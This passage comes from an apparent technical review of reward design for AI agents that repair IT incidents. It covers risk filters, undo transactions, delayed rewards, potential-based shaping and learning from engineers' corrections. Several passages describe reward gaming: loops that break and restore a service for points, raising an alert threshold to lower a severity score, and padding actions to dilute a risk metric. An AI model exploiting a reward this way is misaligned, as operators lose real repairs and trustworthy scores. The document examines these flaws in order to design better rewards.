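- **Blast radius** is the share of the system that the repair can affect. A model estimates how disturbance spreads along the dependencies between services, after learning which services showed unusual readings within 60 seconds of past repairs. The database restart scores 0.70 and the cache clearance 0.10.
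- **Reversibility** is the predicted chance of undoing the repair within a time limit, with slower rollbacks counting for less. The restart scores 0.25 and the cache clearance 0.98.
- **Uncertainty** is the disagreement among five separately trained models that predict the outcome. It tends to be high in situations unlike those in the training data.

A filter rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on even one of these risks. Dai and colleagues say that a single score cannot distinguish the two repairs, which is true of a success probability, but a penalty could depend on the action. If k were ten times the blast radius, the threshold would be 0.875 for the restart and 0.5 for the cache clearance, so the agent would carry out only the safer one. Separate limits are still useful because an operator can see which one blocked a repair.

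In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The runbook specified a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. The agent estimated the restart's irreversibility (1 minus its reversibility) at 0.59, above the limit of 0.55 at that moment, so the filter rejected the restart. The agent drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds. The estimate exceeded the limit by only 0.04, so a slightly lower estimate would have allowed the restart.

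The agent learned offline, which has a characteristic error. An agent can overestimate a repair that nobody tried, since no recorded failure contradicts the estimate. Dai and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

β × (average estimated value of the policy's actions − average estimated value of the recorded actions).

The term lowers the estimates for repairs that the policy favours but the records rarely contain. Without it, the rate of false remediation rose from 0.112 to 0.141.

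The data consisted of 8,320 decision records from 1,664 injected faults on the 41-service test system. To choose a repair, the agent estimates each candidate's chance of success from the eight most similar past incidents and combines this estimate with the value it learned in training. It carries out the best repair that passes the filter, but only if that repair looks better than escalating.

| | Runbook | Trained agent |
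|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.761 | 0.786 |
| False remediation rate | 0.183 | 0.112 |
| Decisions escalated | 0% | 36.5% |

### Who solved the incidents

The success rate includes incidents that people solved after the agent escalated them. If people solved all the escalated incidents, the agent solved about 66% of the rest, compared with 76% for the runbook across all incidents. The agent's own rate would equal the runbook's if people solved about 83% of the escalated incidents, but the paper does not report that share. When Dai and colleagues tightened the cap from 0.20 to 0.05, escalations rose from 18.4% to 48.2% and the success rate rose from 76.8% to 80.3%, so part of the measured success evidently comes from escalating more often.

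The paper also does not say whether the false remediation rate is a share of all decisions or only of executed repairs. The table shows what each definition would imply, assuming that the agent carried out a repair whenever it did not escalate.

| Reported rate is a share of | Agent's executed repairs that fail | Runbook's executed repairs that fail | Agent's decisions that lead to a failed repair |
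|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 17.6% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Executed repairs | 11.2% | 18.3% | 7.1% |

If the failure rate covers all decisions, the agent's repairs were hardly safer than the runbook's, and it reduced failures mainly by attempting fewer repairs. It also exceeded its cap of 0.10. If the rate covers only executed repairs, the agent's repairs failed 39% less often than the runbook's. The agent would then also have stayed within the cap, because training applies the cap to all decisions.

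A fairer comparison gives several learned methods about the same number of escalations. At an escalation rate of roughly 34%, the full agent had a false remediation rate of 0.114, compared with 0.138 for the best alternative, which used a single cap and no separate risk limits. This is reasonable evidence that the agent chooses better than other learned policies. Dai and colleagues did not test a runbook that escalates when the diagnosis is doubtful, and such a simple rule might have achieved much of the same benefit.

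The engineers in the training data were simulated too, by a program that usually picked a suitable repair, picked one at random 25% of the time, and escalated more often when the diagnosis was doubtful and the on-call load was high. The reported average recovery time, apparently in seconds, was 126 for the agent and 138 for the runbook. If 36.5% of decisions had each involved a ten-minute wait for an engineer, those waits would have added 219 seconds to the average. Either the simulated engineers responded unusually fast or the average excluded the time spent waiting for them.

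Dai and colleagues argue that the failure rate in deployment should stay close to the cap, apart from estimation errors. That requires the records to cover every combination of situation and action the agent will meet, which they acknowledge nobody can verify in practice. The random choices in their simulation gave much broader coverage than a company's logs would, since engineers rarely try repairs at random.

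The agent also escalated less often as the load on engineers rose, from 27.8% of decisions at a load of 0.5 to 2.8% at 0.8. This makes sense, and has the same effect as lowering e. But the paper does not report how often repairs failed at high load, when the agent was acting almost entirely alone.

### Whether a service level objective is a condition or a cost

Khilji and colleagues argue for treating the SLO itself as a hard limit because they see it as a condition the system must meet. The autoscaler they re-examined gave the service level ten times the weight of resources in its reward. If both terms run from 0 to 1, saving all resource costs for ten intervals offsets one interval of violation. The autoscaler's designers chose this trade-off, which an operator might never accept.

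Khilji and colleagues want to derive objectives from operational contracts, either as hard constraints or as preferred distributions of outcomes. They also want each action's preconditions, cost and reversibility to be described. They did not train a constrained agent, so they argue from what a service-level objective (SLO) means to operators rather than from a measured improvement.

During an incident, the SLO is often already broken. The checkout is far over its latency target when the alert fires, and even the fastest real repair takes two minutes, so a rule that forbids any action followed by a violation would forbid all five actions and doing nothing. A Lagrange multiplier on violations would keep rising until downtime outweighed every other goal.

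Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for this case and test it on simulated robots. They call a state safe if no violation is happening in it, and feasible if some policy can avoid all violations from there on. In a feasible state, the agent maximises its reward while avoiding all violations. In any other state, it ignores the reward and minimises the discounted sum of violations. They prove that, in a system without randomness, minimising this sum brings the agent back to a feasible state whenever a route exists, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

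Restarting the checkout makes it safe for six hours, but the leak always returns, so the checkout is never feasible under a policy that only restarts it. A rollback makes it feasible after 10 minutes. The objective for broken states would therefore favour the rollback over endless restarts, unless discounting gave the later outages almost no weight.

Ganai and colleagues also object to caps on average cost because they permit some violations. That is a serious defect if the limit is meant to keep a robot from hitting someone, but an SLO's error budget already permits some failures. In Thurgood's example policy, new releases go ahead while the service is within its SLO. Once the service has overspent its error budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and work on the most urgent problems.

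This supports part of the argument by Khilji and colleagues, since an ordinary new feature cannot be released during the freeze, however valuable it is. The policy also remains usable when the SLO is broken, because it stops optional changes but allows repairs. An agent could follow the same rule. After the budget ran out, it could still repair an outage but could not remove replicas to save money.

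Applying the cap to the repair itself can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the shop has 20 minutes of downtime left in its budget, and the faulty release also contains the urgent security fix. A rollback takes 10 minutes, while an escalation takes 30. An agent that must stay within the budget has to roll back, reopening a security hole that the shop considers as bad as 500 minutes of downtime to avoid going 10 minutes over. A hard limit in effect puts an infinite penalty on downtime beyond the budget. The SLO works well as a limit on cost savings and optional changes, but a finite penalty per minute is better for choosing among repairs once an incident has begun.

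### Limits outside the reward

A rule can also compare the system with its condition before the repair, which makes sense even when every target is already broken. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, presented such a rule at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. STRATUS is the operations agent that Clark and colleagues later tested on SREGym. It uses ordinary language models with no extra training, and it handles each repair plan as a transaction:

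1. It locks out its other agents that could change the system and records the current state.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It computes a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, violated service agreements and unhealthy machines. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe.
4. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, it undoes them all and can try another plan.

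STRATUS needs a way to undo every command. It refuses a destructive command or replaces it with a reversible one, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. If the undo works perfectly, the severity after each completed plan is never higher than it was at the start. In one illustration, deploying a faulty program raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Customers still experience the higher severity while the plan runs.

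Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to test whether undoing failed repairs helps, on 13 problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab. The full system, which could retry and undo, solved nine. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt per problem. The sample is small, but the gap is large, probably because each failed attempt left the IT system harder to repair. Retrying also took longer, averaging 812 seconds per problem against 73 for a single attempt.

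These results affect the choice of k. If an agent gets only one attempt and its first plan works in two of 13 cases, it should act only when the harm from a failure is below about 0.18, assuming e = 0. Few failed repairs on a live system do so little harm. A reliable undo reduces the damage from a failure to little more than the lost time and allows further attempts, so the designer can justify a much smaller penalty.

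Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is unrealistic because an application may have its own internal state or may already have affected something outside the system. For example, a rollback cannot recall an email sent to a customer. STRATUS also coordinates only its own agents, so a change by someone else during a repair could invalidate the comparison.

The rule can protect only what the severity score measures. If STRATUS were allowed to raise the checkout's alert threshold, doing so would lower severity by one alert, and STRATUS would keep the change. It would also keep a rollback that reopened a security hole, because the score does not measure security.

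An undo rule intervenes only after a repair has started to do damage. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, check repairs beforehand with a system called GuardedAct. It tries each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the services that replays the last five minutes of telemetry. The blast radius B adds up the services that the simulation predicts will suffer, weighted by their traffic and by how long they suffer. GuardedAct then computes

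confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r),

where Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs and r is a fixed reversibility score, 0.10 for a restart and 0.90 for undoing a configuration change. A repair goes ahead without a human if its confidence is at least 0.6.

In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, a language model that acted without checks recovered the system 64% of the time and degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services. GuardedAct recovered the system 87.4% of the time and degraded 5.2% of those services, but escalated 35% of its actions. Without checks, memory leaks caused the most damage because restarts caused problems in three other services. Restarts in the invented checkout example have no such side effects, so they look safer there than they may be in practice.

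In the study by Cai and colleagues, raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced harm from 12% to under 2%, but it also increased escalations from 5% to 80% and lowered recovery from 94% to 65%. Dai and colleagues instead found that more escalation was associated with more success. The results probably differ because Cai and colleagues count a recovery only if it happens within five minutes. Any comparison of cautious agents depends on whether a slow human repair counts as a success.

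GuardedAct's formula has two weaknesses. Undoing a configuration change always scores at least 0.90, so it passes the default threshold no matter how many services it might disrupt. Bmax also depends on the other candidates, so a restart that is the only option scores 0.10 even if it would affect almost nothing, and a dangerous restart passes if another candidate has at least 2.25 times its blast radius. A fixed limit on blast radius would avoid both problems.

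Limits of this kind can prevent a harmful repair without teaching the agent to avoid it. Dai and colleagues trained their agent with a cap of 0.10 and then added a risk filter, which they say rejects only repairs that training had already made unlikely. Yet when they removed the filter, false remediation rose from 0.112 to 0.201, which is worse than the runbook, and escalations fell from 36.5% to 3.8%. The cap alone had not made the agent cautious enough. An operator who relaxes the filter as the agent gains independence would rely on a policy that still favours many of the repairs the filter used to block.

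## Deciding when to pay: delayed results, short windows and intermediate rewards

A repair can look successful within minutes and fail hours later, so the designer has to decide how long to wait before scoring it. The length of the wait alone can determine which repair the agent learns. Suppose the shop penalises its checkout agent for each minute of outage, and the agent repeats its chosen repair whenever the leak returns.

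| Period over which outage minutes count | Restart the service | Double the replicas | Roll back the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | **2** | 3 | 10 |
| One day | 8 | **6** | 10 |
| Two days | 16 | 12 | **10** |

A restart is best for windows shorter than 6 hours, and doubling the replicas is best for windows of 6 to 36 hours. In longer windows, the agent has to repeat that repair for the third time, which brings its total to 12, so the rollback is best.

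### The discount factor as a window

The discount factor γ works like a window without a sharp edge. Let γ apply per hour, and treat each outage as if it happened all at once. If the agent repeats a repair forever, its discounted outage is:

- Restart: 2 + 2γ⁶ + 2γ¹² + … = 2 / (1 − γ⁶)
- Double the replicas: 3 / (1 − γ¹²)
- Roll back: 10

The restart has the lowest total when the hourly γ is below about 0.891, the extra replicas when it is between 0.891 and 0.971, and the rollback when it is higher. A common setting is 0.99 per step. An agent that acts every five minutes takes 12 steps an hour, so its hourly γ is 0.99¹², or about 0.886, and it would keep restarting the checkout indefinitely. An agent that acts every minute would need a γ above 0.9995 per step to prefer the rollback.

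A high γ doesn't help if the training data omits later results. The 60-second recovery limit in the training data of Dai and colleagues covers only about four readings, because the metrics arrive every 15 seconds. This may suit the faults they injected, such as a killed process or delayed network packets. In the checkout example, even the fastest real repair takes two minutes, so none would count as a success. With a five-minute window, the restart and the extra replicas would count as successes, but the rollback still would not. The labels for blast radius have the same limit, so a service that begins to fail ten minutes after a repair is labelled unharmed.

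Long windows also have drawbacks. A thousand training attempts of two days each would take about five and a half years on one live test system. On a production system, new releases and changes in traffic during those two days also affect the score, regardless of what the agent did.

If the designer injected the fault, the outcome check can run sooner, an hour after the repair. If the leak is still there, the check can add to the penalty the 10 minutes of outage that the eventual rollback will cause. The restart then has a penalty of 12, the extra replicas 13 and the rollback 10.

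### Failures that outlast their trigger

Some failures continue after the event that started them has ended. Engineers call them metastable failures. Clark and colleagues built one for their SREGym benchmark, using a hotel-booking application:

1. They configure the services to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and to retry it up to 30 times.
2. They send the application 3,000 requests a second, a heavy load that it can still handle.
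3. They briefly overload the processors, so replies take longer than 50 milliseconds.
4. Every caller gives up and retries at about the same time. The retries keep the services busy, so replies stay slow even after the processors are free again.

If every request used all its retries, 3,000 requests a second would become 93,000 calls a second. A system that could handle 10,000 calls a second would be unable to catch up after the disturbance, even though it had plenty of spare capacity beforehand.

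Restarting the services clears the backlog and latency falls at once, but the next disturbance can start another storm if the agent leaves the retry settings unchanged. A reward given one minute after the restart would be the same whether or not the agent had also corrected those settings. Even a longer window would miss the difference if no disturbance occurred during it. A stricter check could deliberately overload the processors again before giving the reward.

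Incidents at large companies can also continue long after their trigger ends. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), errors in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, began at 11:48 PM on 19 October and ended at 2:40 AM the next day, but the whole event lasted until 2:20 PM. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that problems in EC2, which rents out virtual machines, got worse after DynamoDB recovered and lasted about 12 more hours. An agent rewarded for ending the database errors would have received its reward with four-fifths of the event remaining.

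### Which action earned the reward

In SREGym, the agents that ended a metastable failure corrected the faulty setting and restarted the affected services. Correcting the setting may have no visible effect while the backlog remains, and the metrics recover only after the restart. If the designer rewards each immediate improvement, the agent is rewarded only for the restart. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a result is called the credit assignment problem.

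Rewarding the agent only at the end of an attempt avoids favouring the last action, but it gives the agent little information. GRPO, in its usual form, gives every action in an attempt the same credit. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested issued about 19 to 28 commands that only read data before they changed anything, and the trainer cannot tell from one final score which of those commands mattered. If reading the release notes raised the chance of a successful repair from 50% to 60%, the trainer would need about 200 attempts with that step and 200 without it before the difference was twice its standard error.

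Slow actions cause a further problem, because the agent can learn from the results of commands that never ran. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes this problem in a simulator where agents defend a network against attackers. Restoring a machine takes five steps, and if the agent chooses another action in the meantime, the simulator silently replaces it with "sleep". Dudman and Bull solve this with "action waiting", which sends the agent no new observations until its current action has finished. A checkout agent that decides every minute needs something similar. Otherwise it could start a rollback, request a restart nine minutes later, just before the rollback takes effect, and wrongly learn that restarts work within a minute.

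### Paying for progress without paying for loops

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards so that an agent learns before the final outcome is known. Giving one point whenever the service recovers is an obvious choice, but it rewards the agent for leaving a fault unfixed, because the agent loses nothing when the service breaks down again. Over 30 days, restarting the leaking checkout would earn 120 points, doubling the replicas 60 and rolling back 1. An agent with permission to break the service could earn even more by repeatedly breaking and restoring it.

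*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising that state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

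F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is the share of services that are healthy, and an agent repairs some services and then breaks them again, so that the share goes from 0.6 to 0.9 and back to 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards are:

| | Pay for improvements only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Repair (0.6 to 0.9) | +0.30 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.21 |
| Breakdown (0.9 to 0.6) | 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.36 |
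| Discounted total | +0.30 | 0.21 − 0.9 × 0.36 = −0.114 |

An agent that left the share at 0.6 for both steps would get −0.06 each time, for a discounted total that is also −0.06 − 0.9 × 0.06 = −0.114. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the loop the same total reward as doing nothing.

The same thing happens with any sequence of states, because the intermediate potentials cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

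If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the number of steps n grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy look best in some system, unless the designer knows more about how that system behaves.

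If attempts have a step limit, the designer should set the potential of the final state to zero. Otherwise the agent keeps a bonus of γⁿΦ(sₙ), which it can increase by restarting the checkout just before the attempt ends.

Shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward. If that reward counts only the first hour of outage, the best policy under it is still to restart the checkout, and good shaping will help the agent learn that policy sooner.

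The ideal potential is the highest total reward the agent can still achieve from each state. For the checkout over a month, without discounting, this is about −10 while the leak remains, because somebody still has to roll back the release, and 0 once the leak is gone. A restart then earns −2 + (−10 + 10) = −2, doubling the replicas earns −3, and a rollback earns −10 + (0 + 10) = 0. The rollback immediately earns the highest reward, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the leak to return.

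A designer who knew the ideal potential exactly would already know the best repair, but a rough estimate can still speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that using the potential to set an agent's initial value estimates leads to the same updates as giving it the shaping rewards. The potential therefore serves as an initial guess at those values, which the agent can correct through experience.

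Potential-based shaping has no effect if the trainer compares only the total rewards of whole attempts, as GRPO usually does. When all the attempts start from the same incident, end at zero potential and use no discounting, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. To benefit from shaping, the trainer has to use the rewards for individual steps.

### Paying for each fall in latency

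*REACH* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2025) used the change in latency as the main reward. Its agent moves running copies of services between large cloud servers and smaller edge servers near the users. The reward for each move is the latency before it minus the latency after it, minus a penalty of 2. An attempt ends when the agent chooses to stay idle or reaches a step limit.

If D₀ is the latency at the start and Dₙ the latency after n moves, the undiscounted total is

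(D₀ − D₁ − 2) + (D₁ − D₂ − 2) + … = D₀ − Dₙ − 2n.

A loop back to the starting arrangement therefore loses 2 points per move. Without discounting, the total also ignores any latency between the start and end of a plan. A plan that takes latency from 300 milliseconds to 250 and then 200 earns 96 points, and so does one that takes it from 300 to 600 and then 200, although users would suffer badly in the middle of the second plan. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Bai and colleagues used, the totals are 95.5 and 92.0, so the agent has only a slight reason to avoid the spike. A penalty for latency at every step would suit incident repair better, because most of the harm comes from the time spent in a bad state.

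Bai and colleagues warn that if the penalty for moving is too high, the agent chooses to stay idle too early in training and stops exploring. Their penalty of 2 is small beside latencies of 100 to 600 milliseconds, but it still discouraged needless moves. In one application, the agent made only four moves after two of the six servers failed. Average latency in that test was 219.9 milliseconds, 7.9% lower than with another reinforcement-learning agent and 19.1% lower than with Kubernetes' default scheduler.

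Bai and colleagues say the stepwise reward makes training more stable. That is plausible, but these results compare scheduling algorithms, so they don't show how the same agent would have done with a single reward at the end.

Chen and colleagues, whose agent places services on edge servers one at a time, also reward each fall in delay. They add a final reward once every service is in place, because the true delay for a whole request can only be measured then. If a placement leaves the delay unchanged, the agent receives a fixed reward, meant to encourage extra copies of a service. This fixed reward doesn't cancel when the rewards from all the steps are added up. The agent can't collect it indefinitely because the number of placements is fixed in advance, but a repair agent with no such limit could.

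### A simplified reward that trained a worse defender

In Dudman and Bull's simulator, five agents each defend a segment of a network, and all receive the same reward for the state of the whole network. Each agent's reward therefore depends heavily on what the other four do. To give each agent a clearer signal, Dudman and Bull replaced the shared reward with the change in health of the agent's own segment since the previous step. Health falls with each connection an attacker holds and each unreliable service, and services on industrial control machines count double.

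The simplified reward left out whether ordinary users could reach the services they needed, which parts of the network mattered most at each stage of the mission, and the explicit penalty for restoring a machine. Because it replaced the original reward instead of adding a potential-based term to it, the guarantee from Ng and colleagues did not apply.

Dudman and Bull then scored every agent on the original reward, over 100 attempts of 500 steps. TERLA, their own design, gives the agent a short list of actions and uses ordinary code to choose the target machine.

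| Agents | Reward used in training | Average score on the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | −6,650 |
| Standard agents with action waiting | Simplified | −6,300 |
| Random actions | None | −5,150 |
| Standard agents | Original | −2,825 |
| Separate TERLA agents | Simplified | −2,773 |
| One TERLA agent used in every segment | Simplified | −2,048 |

The standard agents did worse than agents that acted at random when trained on the simplified reward. The standard agents also restored machines and blocked traffic more often than when trained on the original reward. Both actions can stop an attacker but also disrupt ordinary users, and the simplified reward didn't fully count that harm.

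The simplified reward can't be the whole explanation, because the TERLA agents also trained on it and did well. Dudman and Bull attribute the standard agents' results to their large set of actions and to their being unable to aim those actions at the right machines. TERLA agents also have no action for blocking traffic, so they could not exploit that gap in the reward. The standard agents differed from their counterparts in both the reward and the waiting for actions to finish, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The experiment does show why designers should score an agent on the original objective, since training on the simplified reward appeared to go well.

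### Rewards for steps of an investigation

If only the final diagnosis is rewarded, a nearly correct investigation gets the same reward as one that found nothing useful. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examines 100 cases in which a language model failed to identify the cause of a fault. In 57, the model stopped before it reached the true cause. In 35, it listed the true cause but ranked another explanation higher, and in 8 it found clear evidence of the cause but left it out of its answer. A pass-or-fail reward would be 0 in all 100 cases, although 43 of the investigations had found something useful.

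Clark and colleagues saw similar failures in SREGym. When the fault was a missing setting in a shop's front end, neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. In another problem, where somebody had changed a database password, one agent repeatedly considered the command that sets the password but still blamed a lack of memory.

An obvious remedy, rewarding the agent when it inspects the faulty component, has a weakness. If inspections carry no penalty, the agent can collect this reward by opening every component in turn, without understanding any of them. Rewarding each new piece of evidence has the same weakness.

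Potential-based shaping can instead reward what the agent has learned. In the network example of Littman and colleagues, the best plan begins with a quick test that repairs nothing. If the potential is the negative of the expected time to repair under the best plan, it starts at −15.675. On average, the agent then earns 0 for starting with the test, −0.7 for starting with the quick repair and −4.325 for starting with the thorough repair. The test earns the most because it shortens the remaining repair on average.

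For larger systems, a designer could estimate the potential from past results. In SREGym without added noise, Claude Code's repairs worked in 84% of runs with a correct diagnosis and 54% of runs with a wrong one. If those success rates served as the potentials, training without discounting would add 0.30 to the reward when the agent replaced a wrong working diagnosis with a correct one, and subtract 0.30 if it switched back to a wrong one. Part of the 30-point gap probably exists because some incidents are easier both to diagnose and to repair. That would make the potential a poorer guide, but it would not change which policy is best.

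*ORACL* (2026) takes a different approach to training a language model that finds root causes and allocates computing resources. The model writes four reasoning steps before its answer, and the reward covers the correctness of the causes it names as well as the structure and length of its output. Correctness is an F-score:

F = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

TP is the number of true causes the model predicts, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of false causes it predicts. A β above 1 makes a missed cause count more than a false one, and *ORACL* adds a further penalty if the model misses too many true causes.

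This score gives credit for partial answers, which would help with SREGym's metastable failures. Each combines a faulty setting with a limit on computing resources, and no agent identified both. With β = 1, an agent that named only the faulty setting would score 2/3 instead of 0. A reward for well-structured reasoning is weaker evidence of progress, because a model can write four well-organized steps that lead to the wrong cause.

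*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run continuously, measures each stage of an incident separately. It checks whether the agent linked an alert to the right incident, whether it named exactly the faulty services and the change or file responsible, and how long it took to reach a verified repair. The measurements come from system records instead of a language model's judgement, and the paper suggests using them as training objectives.

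The risk measurement would need changing before it is used for training. It is the share of an agent's actions that reach outside the affected part of the system or break a safety rule. If an agent carries out eight actions, one of them out of scope, and also attempts two forbidden ones, its risk is (1 + 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.3. Adding ten harmless actions would halve that to 0.15 without undoing the risky ones. A fixed penalty for each risky action would remove this incentive to add pointless commands.

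## Learning the reward from engineers and past incidents

Engineers weigh facts that they never write down. One may avoid restarting a payment service because a large customer is closing its accounts that evening, or avoid a rollback because a colleague mentioned that it would undo a security fix. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, point out that no runbook can list every variable in an incident and every possible repair. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) states that operators also rely on a mental model of dependencies, configurations and past failures, and that gaps in this knowledge are a leading cause of delayed repairs.

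If a designer asks engineers what the reward should contain, they will mention only the considerations they remember. The designer can instead infer a reward from their choices: how they correct an agent, which attempts they prefer, and what they did in past incidents.

### Preferring an engineer's correction

Zhang and colleagues used corrections in the last stage of training E2E-REME, their model that writes repair playbooks. Until then, the model had learned from a hand-written reward in simulation. On a live system, they collect corrections as follows:

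1. The model writes a playbook, and a second program executes it.
2. An anomaly detector checks whether the service has recovered.
3. If it has not, an engineer takes over and writes a better playbook.
4. The two playbooks become a training pair, with the engineer's marked as preferred.

The training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs no numerical score. Let f be the incident, a⁺ the engineer's playbook and a⁻ the model's failed one. The model writes playbook a with probability π(a | f), and a frozen copy from before this stage writes it with probability π_ref(a | f). The change in a playbook's log-probability is

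Δ(a) = log π(a | f) − log π_ref(a | f),

and training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(β[Δ(a⁺) − Δ(a⁻)]).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two changes. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the engineer's playbook while halving that of the failed one, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

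The quantity βΔ(a) acts as the inferred reward, but each pair shows only which playbook was better, not by how much, so a correction that prevented a day-long outage has the same weight as one that saved two minutes. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two playbooks' values of Δ. It would fall to the same 0.22 if training cut the probability of the engineer's playbook to half its original value and that of the failed playbook to an eighth. The model would then write other playbooks more often, including some that no engineer has reviewed.

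On the demonstration shop Online Boutique, the share of faults repaired rose at every level of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Before training on corrections | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.96% | 95.65% |
| Medium | 85.71% | 89.80% |
| Hard | 69.62% | 78.75% |

These percentages correspond to about 117 repairs in 151 attempts before and 129 in 152 after. If the attempts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence for an improvement is only moderate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the corrections coming from other services and other types of failure. If they are right, even a small gain suggests that some of what engineers teach carries over to unfamiliar systems. In a separate trial on three production services, engineers recorded 76% to 81% less repair time with E2E-REME, but the trial did not isolate the effect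 of the corrections.

In E2E-REME, engineers write a correction only after a repair has failed, so the data never contain a pair in which a working repair is the worse choice. The model therefore learns nothing from the corrections about repairs that work but do damage. For example, if it restarts the leaking checkout service, the anomaly detector finds a healthy service two minutes later and nobody reviews the decision. Likewise, nobody would review a rollback that fixes the fault but reopens a security hole.

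Engineers could also review a random sample of successful repairs. If one success in 50 does hidden damage, reviewing 5% of 1,000 successes would find about one harmful repair, so it makes sense to review a higher percentage of repairs with a large blast radius.

A feedback button alone would not solve this. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, an agent that supports on-call staff at the cloud provider Volcano Engine. Users under pressure often overlooked the feedback controls, so Vigil would have discarded useful knowledge if it had counted only explicit approval. Its designers now treat approval as sufficient but not necessary for keeping knowledge, and Vigil reviews the conversation when nobody has left feedback.

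### Inferring a reward from better and worse attempts

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The original version assumes that the behaviour was optimal, which is rarely true of incident records. Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, avoid this assumption by learning from pairs of attempts in which one was better than the other. Their framework, DT-MDP-CE, improves agents that diagnose incidents:

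1. Several language models diagnose faults in 12 scenarios from the benchmark ITBench, producing 819 attempts with 12,079 turns in total.
2. A program reduces each turn to a state and an action from a finite list. In the simplest version, the state records whether the agent currently considers each component healthy, the origin of the fault, or a casualty of it. The action is the component to inspect next.
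3. A language model scores each attempt against the known fault, including how well the agent traced the fault's path through the system. The scores determine which attempt in each pair is better.
4. A small neural network learns a reward for each step, so that better attempts have higher totals.
5. Conservative offline learning turns this reward into a policy.
6. During a new diagnosis, the policy guides the original agent by suggesting components in its prompt, skipping unpromising ones or changing their order. The language model itself needs no retraining.

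In step 4, let R be the total inferred reward of an attempt. The loss for one pair is

L = −log [e^R(better) / (e^R(better) + e^R(worse))].

If the better attempt has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 2.13.

Any step that both attempts share cancels out of the comparison. Suppose two agents first inspect the checkout service. One then inspects the new release and correctly blames it, while the other inspects the database and blames that. The loss falls if the network raises the reward for inspecting the release or lowers the reward for inspecting the database. Many such comparisons can yield a reward for each step, although the judge scored only whole attempts. However, different sets of step rewards may explain the same ranking. If the better diagnoses also tend to be shorter, a fixed penalty for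 every step could reproduce much of the ranking without identifying any useful evidence.

Yang and colleagues tested the framework on six new scenarios, with 15 runs of each. They compared it with three alternatives: the original agent, a policy trained only on whether the final cause was correct, and a policy that copied recorded actions. Policies trained on the inferred reward had the best average rank, while the alternatives were often statistically indistinguishable. The framework's advantage over the original agent was statistically significant when the state included each component's type or its position in the dependency graph, but not when it used names alone.

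The paper plots success rates without giving their values, but it does report how much text the model read and how long diagnosis took. With states based on the dependency graph, skipping unpromising components reduced the text from 439,000 to 305,000 tokens and the time from 841 to 778 seconds. Adding suggestions to the prompt instead increased them to 571,000 tokens and 986 seconds.

The comparison supports inferring rewards for individual steps, but it covered only six scenarios from one benchmark. It doesn't show whether the method can learn engineers' unwritten priorities, because a language model ranked the attempts using criteria that covered only the diagnosis. Engineers could rank the attempts instead, since the method requires only a judgment of which of two attempts was better.

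Even then, the inferred reward could depend only on facts included in the state. If the state left out the contents of a release, engineers' objections to rollbacks that removed a security fix would also lower the reward for safe rollbacks.

### Google's record of what responders did

Google reconstructs what its responders did in past incidents, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort the resulting data into three grades:

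- **Bronze** labels come from a program that follows rules of thumb.
- **Silver** labels also come from a program, but Google has calibrated their reliability against gold labels and requires a minimum quality.
- **Gold** labels have been verified by human experts.

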